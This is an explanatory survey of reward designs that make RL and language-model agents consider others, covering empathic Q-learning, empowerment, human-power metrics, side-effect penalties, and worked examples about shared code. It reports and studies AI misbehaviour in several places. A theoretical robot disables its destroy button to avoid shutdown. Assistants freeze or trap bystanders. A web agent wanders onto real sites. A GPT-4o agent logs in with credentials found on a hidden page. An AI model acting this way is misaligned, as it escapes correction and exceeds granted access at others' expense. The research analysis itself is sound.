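The simplest stand-in is the agent's own value function, applied to the place where the other agent is. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took the idea from the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. Their agent learns an ordinary estimate Q of its own future reward, using a neural network instead of a table. After each step it also constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and looks up the highest Q there. A second network, which chooses the agent's actions, learns to predict a weighted average:

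- β · (r + γ · max Q(s′)) + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s′ with the places swapped)

Bussmann and colleagues call β the selfishness weight. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary learner, and at β = 0 it considers only the other agent. The ratio of the caring coefficients, α2/α1, is (1 − β)/β, so at β = 0.5 the agent weights both equally, and at β = 0.25 it weights the other agent three times as much as itself.

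Both terms use the ordinary Q, so the formula scores each action as if the agent were considerate for one step and selfish afterward. The Toronto group's acting agent instead accounts for the auxiliary reward when planning its whole episode.

In the first grid, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 for every step it keeps running, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the episode, and a harmed cat disappears. The cat is the only danger, so a selfish robot lives longer if it gets rid of the cat. Over five runs per setting, robots with a lower β harmed fewer cats, but learned more slowly and survived for less time. They eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary learner with a hand-set penalty of 100 for harming the cat also did less harm. The swap made that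 penalty unnecessary, because the robot had learned from its own collisions what the cat stood to lose.

The second grid is about sharing. A robot and a human, who again moves at random, collect nine batteries. Each collector earns 1.0 for its first battery, 0.9 for its second, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measure equality as twice the smaller of the two rewards, divided by their sum. If the two collect all nine batteries between them, some possible splits are:

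| Robot's batteries | Human's batteries | Robot's reward | Human's reward | Sum | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

The robot took fewer batteries as β fell. It hoarded them at β = 1, the split was most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human. The most equal split also gives the largest sum, which agrees with the Craft-World result that equal weights maximise the total.

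The stand-in is slightly wrong even here, because the robot's Q is calculated as if the human collected batteries as skilfully as the robot does. The human actually wanders at random, so a battery left behind is worth less to the human than the robot estimates.

Larger errors would come from differences in abilities or tastes. An empathic agent that imagines itself in the other agent's place does not imagine having its allergy, so in the Peanut kitchen it would clean without disinfecting, just like the Krakovna-style baseline. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. They suggest that the other agent could signal when it has suffered a large loss. They acknowledge that they coded the swap by hand, that the robot could imagine the cat's position even when it could not see the cat, and that the method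 considers only one other agent.

### Opening a door to give somebody more choices

Another approach drops the assumption that the other agent has the same likes and dislikes. Whatever somebody wants, it usually helps to have more options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, therefore reward an "altruistic agent" for the number of choices open to another agent, the leader. The altruistic agent has no task of its own, so there are no caring coefficients to set. They define choice in three ways:

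- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, which is high when many states are about equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In the small grids, the altruistic agent estimates these from the leader's observed moves. It counts how often the leader makes each move in each state, and assumes that its own position will not change for the next n steps.

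The agent never sees the leader's reward, but the leader already knows its goal and acts on it, so the agent gets some information about the goal by watching. If the leader always walked straight to its target, it would have exactly one possible state after n steps, and so no measurable choice anywhere. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the leader is somewhat random and chooses better actions more often, but not always.

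The experiments used two small grids. In the door task, a wall with a door separates the leader from an apple, and the door stays open only while the altruistic agent stands on a switch that the leader can't use. In the hallway task, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end hallway. The leader needs no help, but two agents can't share a square, so the altruistic agent can block the entrance. The researchers first trained the leader for 300,000 steps beside a randomly acting partner, then fixed its policy and trained the altruistic agent.

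The experiments varied the horizon n (1, 3 or 12 steps) and the altruistic agent's discount factor (0.1 or 0.7). With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the agent stood on the switch in the door task and kept well away from the hallway. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, it left the door shut, and the leader never got the apple. With short horizons and the higher discount factor, it stood at the entrance to the hallway and kept the leader out. All ten simulations of each setting gave the same outcome. Training both agents together from scratch didn't change the outcomes.

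An older method, Assistance via Empowerment, was more sensitive to the choice of horizon. Of the twelve horizons that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and kept the hallway clear only at 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both tasks. It failed in both at 10, the horizon in the original code.

### Why a short horizon turns help into obstruction

The same reward can produce both behaviours, as an invented floor plan shows. A three-by-three room leads into a hallway three squares long, with an apple at the end. The leader can stay still or move one square per step. The table gives its discrete choice, ignoring any square in the room that the altruistic agent occupies.

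| Where the leader is | Squares it could reach in 1 step | Squares it could reach in 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the apple, at the end of the hallway | 2 | 12 |
| In the room, with the hallway open | 3 to 5 | 12 |
| In the room, with the hallway blocked | 3 to 5 | 9 |

At n = 1, a leader that stays next to the apple has a choice value of 2, the lowest in the grid. The altruistic agent gets more reward by keeping the leader in the room, where its choice value is always at least 3. At n = 12, the leader can reach every square from anywhere, and blocking the hallway puts three squares out of its reach, so the agent gets more reward by staying out of the hallway.

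The discount factor matters because helping can take several steps. Suppose the altruistic agent needs three steps to reach the switch and then earns 1 extra per step while it stands there. The discounted value of that reward at the start is γ³/(1 − γ), which is 1.14 at γ = 0.7 but only 0.0011 at γ = 0.1. With the lower factor, the agent would rather stand anywhere that immediately increases the leader's choice by 0.01.

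Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend the long horizon and high discount factor because that combination worked in both tasks. But they knew it worked only because they could see whether the leader got the apple. A designer who didn't know what the leader wanted would see a high reward in the blocked hallway and have no reason to suspect a problem. The approach doesn't need a hand-written value function, but someone still has to choose the horizon and check it against the leader's actual goal.

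### Picking apples and sharing out supplies

The apple-foraging task is larger and uses neural networks. To pick an apple, two agents have to stand on different sides of it at the same time. The researchers trained a pair of agents on a shared reward, kept one as the leader, and gave it a new partner that earned reward only for the leader's immediate choice.

In an initial check, the leader had more immediate choice when it collected more reward. With a cooperative partner, it collected 94.3 per cent of the possible reward and its immediate choice averaged 55.3 per cent of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 4.0 and 19.1 per cent. A leader that waits alone beside an apple has only one sensible action, so its choice is low until a partner joins it. Over five runs, the altruistic partner did about as well as one that received the leader's reward, and far better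 than a random partner or one trained to visit as many states as possible.

Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the reward for this task directly from the leader's policy network, rather than estimating it from observations, to keep estimation errors out of the comparison. The result is therefore good evidence that rewarding immediate choice encourages helpful behavior in this game, but not that an outside observer could measure that choice. The same applies to their game of tag, in which three altruistic agents learned to get between a leader and its pursuers. These agents also received a small penalty for leaving the arena, so their reward wasn't based only on the leader's choice.

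Another experiment has no map. At each step the altruistic agent receives one unit each of supplies X, Y and Z and distributes them between two consumers. One consumer asks for X or Y with equal probability, and the other asks for Y or Z. Each can store at most one unit of each supply, and a request fails if the consumer doesn't have the supply requested. With random distribution, 33.6 per cent of requests failed. Agents trained on the consumers' choice had failure rates between 7.1 and 8.2 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for an agent trained on the actual failures.

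These numbers are close to what hand calculations give. If the agent distributes at random, a consumer has the unit it asks for two thirds of the time, so a third of the requests fail. The best policy gives every X to the first consumer, every Z to the second, and each Y to whoever lacks one. In the long run, one of the consumers then has no Y in a third of the steps and asks for it half the time. One request therefore fails every six steps, or one in twelve requests (8.3 per cent). In short episodes the exact figure depends on the initial stocks. The altruistic agent did as well as any agent could, but the consumers' behaviour revealed their preferences, because a consumer never uses the kind of supply it dislikes.

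### Empowerment in place of return

Franzmeyer and colleagues' entropic choice is closely related to empowerment, the measure that Yang and colleagues used for their bystanders, and the two can be equal when outcomes are deterministic. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and a later state, which is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The original definition takes the highest value over all ways of choosing actions. *Effective* empowerment, which most of the experiments on assistance use, is calculated from the way the agent actually chooses.

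In a one-step example, an agent picks at random among five actions, which are staying still and trying to move in each of four directions. It stays in place if a box or wall is in the way.

| Open sides | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0 |

Boxing a person in removes all their empowerment and usually most of their return. In less extreme cases, one can fall without the other. If only one side is open and the person's goal lies that way, they lose 1.6 bits of empowerment but reach the goal just as quickly. If all four sides are open but the goal is behind a locked door ten squares away, their return falls sharply while their one-step empowerment stays at 2.32 bits.

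The Toronto grids contain similar cases. Walking through the garden doesn't restrict where the owner can go, so an agent rewarded for the owner's empowerment would trample the flowers. An agent rewarded for the next cook's empowerment would preheat the oven even for a cook who wants a salad. It would disinfect the Peanut kitchen only if its model included that this cook can't work in a kitchen that is clean but not disinfected. With an empowerment reward, the designer doesn't need to know people's goals but still has to know what they are able to do.

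It is also hard to compute outside small worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that most earlier work used tabular settings, where the program can list every state. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) has to approximate it for language models.

### A key, a locked door and a robot that steps aside

A different stand-in counts the goals that somebody could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that empowerment says nothing about goals and assumes a perfectly rational actor. Their robot considers a wide range of possible goals without guessing which one the human has. For each goal it estimates V, roughly the probability that the human would achieve it, allowing for human mistakes. It then calculates:

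- X = the sum of V² over all possible goals
- the human's power = log₂ X, in bits
- the robot's reward = −(the sum of 1/X over all humans)^1.1

Squaring V makes reliable options count for more. Two options that are certain to work give X = 2, or 1 bit, while four outcomes that each have a probability of one half give X = 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 0 bits. Summing 1/X across people protects those with few options. If two people each have X = 2, the sum is 1. If the robot reduces one of them to X = 1, the sum is above 1 however many options the other gains, so the robot never gains from taking away somebody's last choice. The rule therefore falls between the expected-return and worst-case rules from the doll grid.

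Heitzig and Potham tested the reward in one small grid with a robot and a human behind a locked door that only the robot could open. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The reward favors moving aside because the human's power depends on how many squares they can reach. For example, if the human has 5 squares on their side and there are 15 beyond the door, opening it raises the human's power from log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits to log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, ignoring mistakes and delays. A robot that stayed in the doorway would bring it back down to 2.32.

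The robot did not make the mistake that Franzmeyer and colleagues' agent made in the hallway. Heitzig and Potham used a discount factor of 0.99 for both robot and human, so distant squares counted almost in full, and a dead end was one more goal the human could achieve. But they chose this and all the other settings by hand and used only one map. The map had only one human, so the experiment could not test the part of the reward that compares people. No possible goal on this map gives the human a reason to want the door locked, so maximising the human's options has the same result as helping with the human's actual goal.

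Their calculations for simpler situations are less reassuring. They predict that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can never help the human again. This prediction also holds in the revised theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). Other predictions depend on details. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, a robot following the 2025 formula asks for confirmation twice before it carries out an order. Under the 2026 formula, which also discounts the time spent on confirming, it asks once. The 2026 paper adds no grid experiments and leaves testing to a companion paper.

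### One user, one bystander and 400 maps

The experiments above used choice and power as proxies for the return of the agent that the learner was helping. Yang and colleagues instead use empowerment to measure harm to a bystander whom their assistant's reward leaves out. They call their collection of generated grids Disempower-Grid.

The user and the bystander each head for a goal square, earn a reward of 1 on reaching it, and then receive a new goal somewhere else. They don't learn. Both use A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, so a blocked bystander keeps trying to get through and never bargains or retaliates. The assistant trains for 1.25 million steps on each map, which takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

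Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode of 50 steps, with later steps discounted slightly. Call this total J. The assistant's disempowerment of the bystander is then:

- D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

The reference assistant is the randomly acting one, so a map counts as a case of disempowerment when D is above zero.

To estimate empowerment in a given state, the published procedure tries each possible first action many times, lets all agents move at random afterwards, and records where the bystander is after three steps. The simulated assistant therefore moves at random too, whereas the formal definition has it follow its learned policy. An assistant that has learned to stay in a doorway would wander off in the simulation, so the estimate probably understates the harm from persistent blocking.

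The table gives the share of maps on which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 maps per row. The caption refers to the assistant disempowering "the user", but the definition and the discussion are both about the bystander, so this must be a mistake.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to get the user to its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
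| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without being on the grid itself | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points. The two objectives differ significantly only in the bottom two rows, where the assistant is most capable. Harm did not always increase with capability. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so gets in the bystander's way less often.

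They attribute the 96 per cent to the assistant treating the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and freezing the bystander to stop them. An assistant with the empowerment objective assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's future, so it has little to gain from freezing anybody. The rate of 27 per cent may also be low partly because the trained assistant is compared with a random one. If the random assistant can also freeze the bystander, it will sometimes do so by accident, which makes the trained assistant look better in the comparison.

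A rate near 50 per cent means that the bystander was about as likely to be worse off with the trained assistant as with one that pushed boxes at random. Only three of the eight rates, 27, 31 and 96 per cent, are far from 50. The other five, from 43 to 61 per cent, are weak evidence that training the assistant made things worse for bystanders in general, though it clearly did on some maps. Yang and colleagues do not report a comparison with no assistant, which would show whether the bystander would have been better off if the user had no helper.

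### What generated maps can show

On the maps with the most disempowerment, Yang and colleagues found behaviour that nobody had written into the layout:

- An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage out of them and stood inside it until the user came by. This did not happen in every run.
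- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user.

Whether the assistant harmed the trapped bystander depends on the reference used for comparison. The assistant did nothing to the bystander, but its inaction counts as harm because a random assistant would eventually have moved the box. Under the negative-change rule, which compares with the initial state, leaving the box alone would count as harmless.

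With generated maps, researchers can also change the reward while keeping the layouts fixed. The 27 and 96 per cent figures come from the same 100 layouts, so the gap between them must be due to the objective.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the assistant disempowers the bystander overall if its harmful choices take more from the bystander than all its other actions can give back. This theorem adds little to the measurements, because the maps are needed to find out how often that condition holds.

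The rates apply only to the kind of map that the program generates, which is not an even sample of all possible maps. The program draws random walls on a 5 × 5 grid, looks for a starting square with few open neighbours, puts the user there and surrounds it with boxes. It then places the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and discards the map if the bystander can't reach its goal. So the user typically starts out stuck and the bystander has a clear route. This gives the assistant something useful to do, but it also means the bystander has more to lose than the user. On maps where both started out stuck, an assistant that cleared boxes for the user might free the bystander as well, and the rates could be lower.

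## Do the results carry over to larger environments and language-model agents?

The Toronto grids are small enough for a program to keep a table entry for every state and action. In their conference paper, Alamdari and colleagues write that it would be interesting to consider other agents in more complicated environments such as SafeLife, the collection of grid tasks from the SARL experiments. A brief search found no test of their reward in SafeLife, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. Other groups have tried related rewards in larger settings, and their results show which gridworld findings depend on small grids.

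### A side-effect penalty in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to finish a task in SafeLife without disturbing everything else. SafeLife follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell comes alive, dies or stays as it is depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves around and can create or destroy living cells next to it, and a disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has moved on. SafeLife has billions of states, some random events and a program that generates new maps.

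The agent earned reward for growing grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones, depending on the task. Its effects on green cells did not change the reward. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with the pattern that would have developed without the agent.

Their method, Attainable Utility Preservation, changes the reward for taking action a in state s to:

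- r(s, a) − λ · |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, wait)|

Q₁ estimates how well the agent itself could do on an auxiliary task, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Any action that changes this estimate, compared with waiting for one step, lowers the reward. In earlier experiments on small grids, the method needed many randomly generated auxiliary tasks, but in SafeLife one was enough. A neural network trained on 100,000 random steps compressed each view of the world into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward.

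The table compares these agents with agents that the same learning algorithm trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Growing cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Growing cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

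A simpler penalty, based on the number of cells that differ from the initial state, prevented more side effects in two of the tasks, but agents with this penalty always earned less task reward. Where cells appeared at random, they usually earned none.

In two SafeLife tasks, the agents with the auxiliary penalty earned more task reward than the agents without it. This could not have happened in the Toronto grids. An agent without a penalty maximises only task reward, so if it finds its best policy, no other agent can earn more. The SafeLife agents without a penalty must therefore have fallen short of their best policy. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty made learning easier by acting as a hint about the task. So if somebody repeated the Craft-World sweep in SafeLife, the acting agent's own return might rise with α2 in places, although the monotonicity proof rules this out for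 best policies.

### Whose abilities does the penalty protect?

Turner and colleagues state that they neither assume nor model another agent. Q₁ is the acting agent's own, like the value functions in the Krakovna-style baseline. Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary auxiliary task was enough because destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once.

If so, the penalty would also protect other people from general damage, such as spoiled food that nobody can use. Like the baseline, it would not make an agent disinfect the Peanut kitchen. It would also discourage the agent from preheating the oven for the next cook, because the formula penalises a change in either direction.

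Raising the weight also has different effects in the two environments. The acting agent in Craft-World worked harder for the second agent at high values of α2, while the agent in SafeLife stopped moving at high values of λ, because standing still is the surest way to avoid changing anything.

In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues trained each agent on eight maps and tested it on the same eight. When they used more maps, side effects tended to increase, although agents with the penalty still caused fewer than agents without it. The Toronto grids had only one map each, so they could not show this effect.

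### Helping a cook from an estimate

SafeLife has no second agent to help or harm. *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, does. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant there to raise a simulated human's effective empowerment. Neural networks learned from recorded play which later states tend to follow which actions. The assistant's reward was an estimate of:

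- log [ P(later state, given the state and the human's action) / P(later state, given the state alone) ]

Suppose a human who steps towards a door has a 0.6 probability of then being in the next room, and that probability averages 0.2 over all the human's possible steps. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm is 1.58 bits. If a box blocks the door, stepping towards it makes no difference, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The assistant therefore gains by moving the box.

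Myers and colleagues first tested this in a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of the human's way. With 2 blocks, their method learned more slowly than the older one, Assistance via Empowerment, but eventually did as well. With 5, 7 and 10 blocks, their method earned far more reward, and the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

In *Overcooked*, the networks took images as input, and the simulated human was a policy trained to imitate recorded play. The table gives the reward for each kitchen layout.

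| Layout | Estimated empowerment | Inferred reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new assistant beat the random one by 21, 40 and 32 per cent. In the Cramped Room, two assistants that estimated what would help the human did much worse than one that acted at random, and the older empowerment method scored only 5.13. Using a poor estimate of someone's interests was therefore worse than using none, a risk that the Toronto group named but did not test.

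The training reward in this work represents the human's interests as empowerment. The assistant has no task of its own, so there are no caring coefficients. The human is the only other agent. Myers and colleagues write that a designer has to decide whom to empower, and that reversing the reward's sign would produce an assistant that takes power away, much as a negative α2 would.

Myers and colleagues also prove that empowerment sets a lower limit on the human's average return. The proof assumes that the horizon is long enough, that the human can reach every state, and that the human's reward function is equally likely to be any of a very wide range. In the terms of the considerate reward, the last assumption means that the value-function set contains almost every reward anybody could have, all equally likely. It includes the allergic cook, but also a cook who wants a dirty kitchen. A high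 average over such a set doesn't guarantee a high return for any one person. They give the example of a family who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would oppose the decision.

### From gridworlds to "agentic AI"

In their 2024 note, Alamdari and colleagues apply the considerate reward to agentic AI, systems that act with little supervision. They argue that such an agent doesn't have to adopt other people's preferences or follow social norms, though norms may be useful tools for increasing everyone's welfare, or by-products of doing so. They also suggest that members of a group could vote on a shared value function for the agent to use.

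None of the grid experiments described in the note involves a language model. The reward formula could apply outside grids, since it uses only states, rewards and value functions. But the note does not specify who would supply a value function for each person affected by, for example, an agent that books meeting rooms for a whole company.

### Training a language model to leave decisions to the user

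*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a way to include one person's interests in a language model's training. The model suggests the next piece of a program, and the user accepts or rejects it and continues typing. The researchers reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result while typing text that anyone could have predicted, so an assistant should write that part and stop where a real choice begins.

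They turned this into a rule for choosing training examples. The program takes an existing piece of code, picks a point in it, and finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a probability above 2^−η. The assistant then learns to produce exactly that continuation and stop.

Suppose the next five tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The combined probability is 0.83 for the first four and 0.33 for all five. With η = 0.32, the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the user. With η = 4, the limit is 0.06, and it learns to write all five and perhaps more.

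The researchers used η = 0.32 in simulations, where a second language model played the programmer. On 554 competitive programming problems, a small assistant trained this way more than doubled the success rate of the strongest baseline. In a study with 18 people, they used η = 4 because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. They compared the assistant with an untrained model whose suggestions they capped at 20 tokens.

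| | Trained assistant | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The reported p-value for the preference, 0.015, matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). People turned down most suggestions from both assistants, so the study supports the modest claim that people preferred an assistant that interrupted less often and stopped sooner.

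It is also weaker evidence about people than it first appears, because the training examples were another language model's attempted solutions, including failed ones, rather than the human-written text the method is meant to learn from.

The training signal here reflects the user's interests only through the predictability of the text, and it doesn't reflect anyone else's. Competitive programming problems are self-contained, so there was nobody else to help or harm. In shared code, a line that deletes something another team needs can be as predictable as a line that closes a bracket, and the assistant would learn to write both under this rule.

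### Measuring a language-model agent's influence

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured empowerment but did not reward agents for it. They estimated how much an agent's own actions influenced later states, using learned scores similar to those of Myers and colleagues but computed from text. In a 5 × 5 grid described in words and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates closely followed the exact values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

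They then applied the method to WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, agents with more empowerment earned more reward. On the fourth, a shopping site, empowerment and reward were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices.

Some of the errors would matter if a designer used such an estimate in a considerate reward:

- On the forum site, one model left the simulation in 40 per cent of its attempts and wandered off to real websites. It reached many new states, so its estimated empowerment was high, but it failed its tasks.
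- In a customer-service test, small models invented many kinds of invalid commands and received many different error messages. The estimate counted this variety as influence, and the smallest models scored highest.

If the same method measured a colleague's influence, a system in which each of the colleague's commands failed in a different way could receive a high score. An agent trained to raise that score might break things in varied ways.

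Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from one site. An agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found the username and password on a hidden page and logged in by itself in 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment rose when it typed valid credentials (0.268 bits on average) but not invalid ones (−0.094 bits; the method can produce small negative values). A monitor could therefore flag such a step without anyone listing it in advance. But the measure covers only the agent's gains, so it leaves out any harm to the site's owner or customers.

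### A coding agent in a shared repository

Yang and colleagues give the example of a developer's coding assistant whose changes to shared infrastructure break other developers' work. To train such an agent with the considerate reward, a designer would have to fill in every term that the experimenters filled in for Craft-World.

| Term | In Craft-World | In a shared code repository |
|---|---|---|
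| The acting agent's reward | −1 per step | The agent's working time, and whether it completes the requested change |
| The others | One agent with a known task | Colleagues, teams whose programs use the code, and customers, not all of whom the designer can list |
| Their value functions | Exact values from Q-learning | Estimates of how long each person will need for their next task |
| Terminal state | The agent leaves the grid | The agent proposes a change, or somebody merges it, or customers receive it |
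| Initial state | The grid before the agent moves | The code before the change, which other people keep editing |
| Caring coefficient | One number, with everybody losing 1 per step | The worth of a colleague's minute, compared with a minute of the agent's time |

The choice of terminal state determines which harms count. If the episode ends when the agent proposes a change, the change first affects its reviewers, and a considerate agent would learn to write short changes that are easy to check. If the episode ends when customers receive the new version, the reward has to cover everybody who uses the product. Unlike the second agent in Craft-World, the reviewers don't follow fixed policies, because they can reject a change, ask for a different one or lose trust in the agent.

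A reference state is easier to define for a code repository than for a robot halfway through carrying a box, at least until other people start to build on the agent's change. Version control, which records every edit, can reconstruct the code without that change even after others have continued working. A designer could then run the same tests on both versions.

The options rule also fits well. A team's initiation set could be all versions of the code that pass its tests, which a computer can check automatically. But the rule would ignore changes that create extra work for the team while leaving the tests passing, and a team without tests would have no initiation set.

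Tests that pass also reveal little about what people believe. If a function starts returning metres instead of feet and all the tests still pass, a colleague who expects feet will make mistakes later. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) report in *Epistemic Side Effects* that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can be extended to avoid some of these harms, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

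### The same arithmetic, with one team missing

Suppose somebody asks an agent to rename a function in a shared library. Three teams use the old name, and each would need 40 minutes to repair its programs if the name disappeared. A fourth team uses it from another repository and would lose 400 minutes, but the designer doesn't know about that team. If the agent keeps the old name working, the library's maintainers will later spend 10 minutes tidying up. These numbers are invented.

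| What the agent does | Agent's extra minutes | Three known teams lose | Maintainers lose | Unknown team loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the function and stops | 0 | 120 | 0 | 400 |
| Keeps the old name working as well | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Updates every use it can find and removes the old name | 30 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The calculation is the same as for the favours in Craft-World. If a minute of the agent's time counts as much as a minute of a person's, the agent keeps the old name when α2 is between 5/110 (about 0.05) and 25/10 (2.5), and updates every use when α2 is higher. At equal weights it keeps the old name.

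But a program's time may be worth much less than a person's. If a minute of the agent's time is worth a tenth of a colleague's, the break-even weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.25. At α2 = 1, the agent now updates every use and removes the old name. This saves the maintainers 10 minutes, and the extra agent time is worth only 2.5 minutes of a colleague's. It is the right choice for the people in the reward, but it does serious harm to the fourth team, which the reward leaves out.

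At α2 = 0.1, the agent would have kept the old name, and the fourth team would have lost nothing. Raising the weight therefore harmed that team, even though the monotonicity proof holds. The proof covers only the total for people whose values are in the reward, so anyone the designer leaves out can lose as the weight rises.

A designer could instead write "consider the other teams" in the agent's prompt. A language model may well infer from its training data that a fourth team could exist, which a set of value functions does not do by itself. But the prompt has no caring coefficient, so the designer doesn't know how much of its own time the agent would give up for others. They could estimate this by offering the agent choices like those in the table, varying the number of minutes, and noting where it switches. The switching point would imply a break-even weight, which they could compare with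 the weight they wanted.

### What the grids supplied for free

The trade-off between two endings depends only on the acting agent's loss, the others' gain and the weight, so it is the same in a grid with 50 states and a repository with millions of lines. In the Toronto grids, the values were also exact and the learner found the best policy, but neither holds in larger environments.

The monotonicity proof can be repeated for a learner that only comes close. As before, G is the acting agent's own return, H is the others' expected return, and policies A and B are the ones learned at weights a and b, with b larger than a. Suppose that each policy's total is at most e below the best possible total at its weight. Then:

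- G(A) + a · H(A) ≥ G(B) + a · H(B) − e
- G(B) + b · H(B) ≥ G(A) + b · H(A) − e

Adding the two lines gives H(B) ≥ H(A) − 2e/(b − a). If e is 5 steps and the weight rises from 1 to 2, the others may lose up to 10 steps. If the weight rises only from 1 to 1.01, as in the Craft-World sweep, the limit is 1,000 steps, which is too loose to be useful. In a large environment, a designer should therefore compare weights that are far apart and expect the curve between them to be jagged. If the estimated values are also wrong by up to d, the others may lose another 2d.

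Errors in the values don't cancel out either, because the agent searches for endings that look good. Suppose there are 20 ways to finish a task, each of which makes the others lose 10 minutes, and each estimate of that loss has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The agent chooses the ending with the lowest estimate, which will be about 0.7 minutes on average, although the real loss is still 10. With α2 = 1, the agent might use several minutes of its own time to reach an ending that is no better than the rest.

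Better estimates need a lot of data. In a repository, unlike in a deterministic grid, colleagues' working times vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. If these times have a standard deviation of 60 minutes and two endings differ by 10 minutes on average, a designer would need to observe about 560 cases of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Having the same colleague do the same task on both versions would remove some of this variation, but people remember the first attempt when they make the second. Simulated colleagues would avoid this problem, but they would need to resemble real ones.
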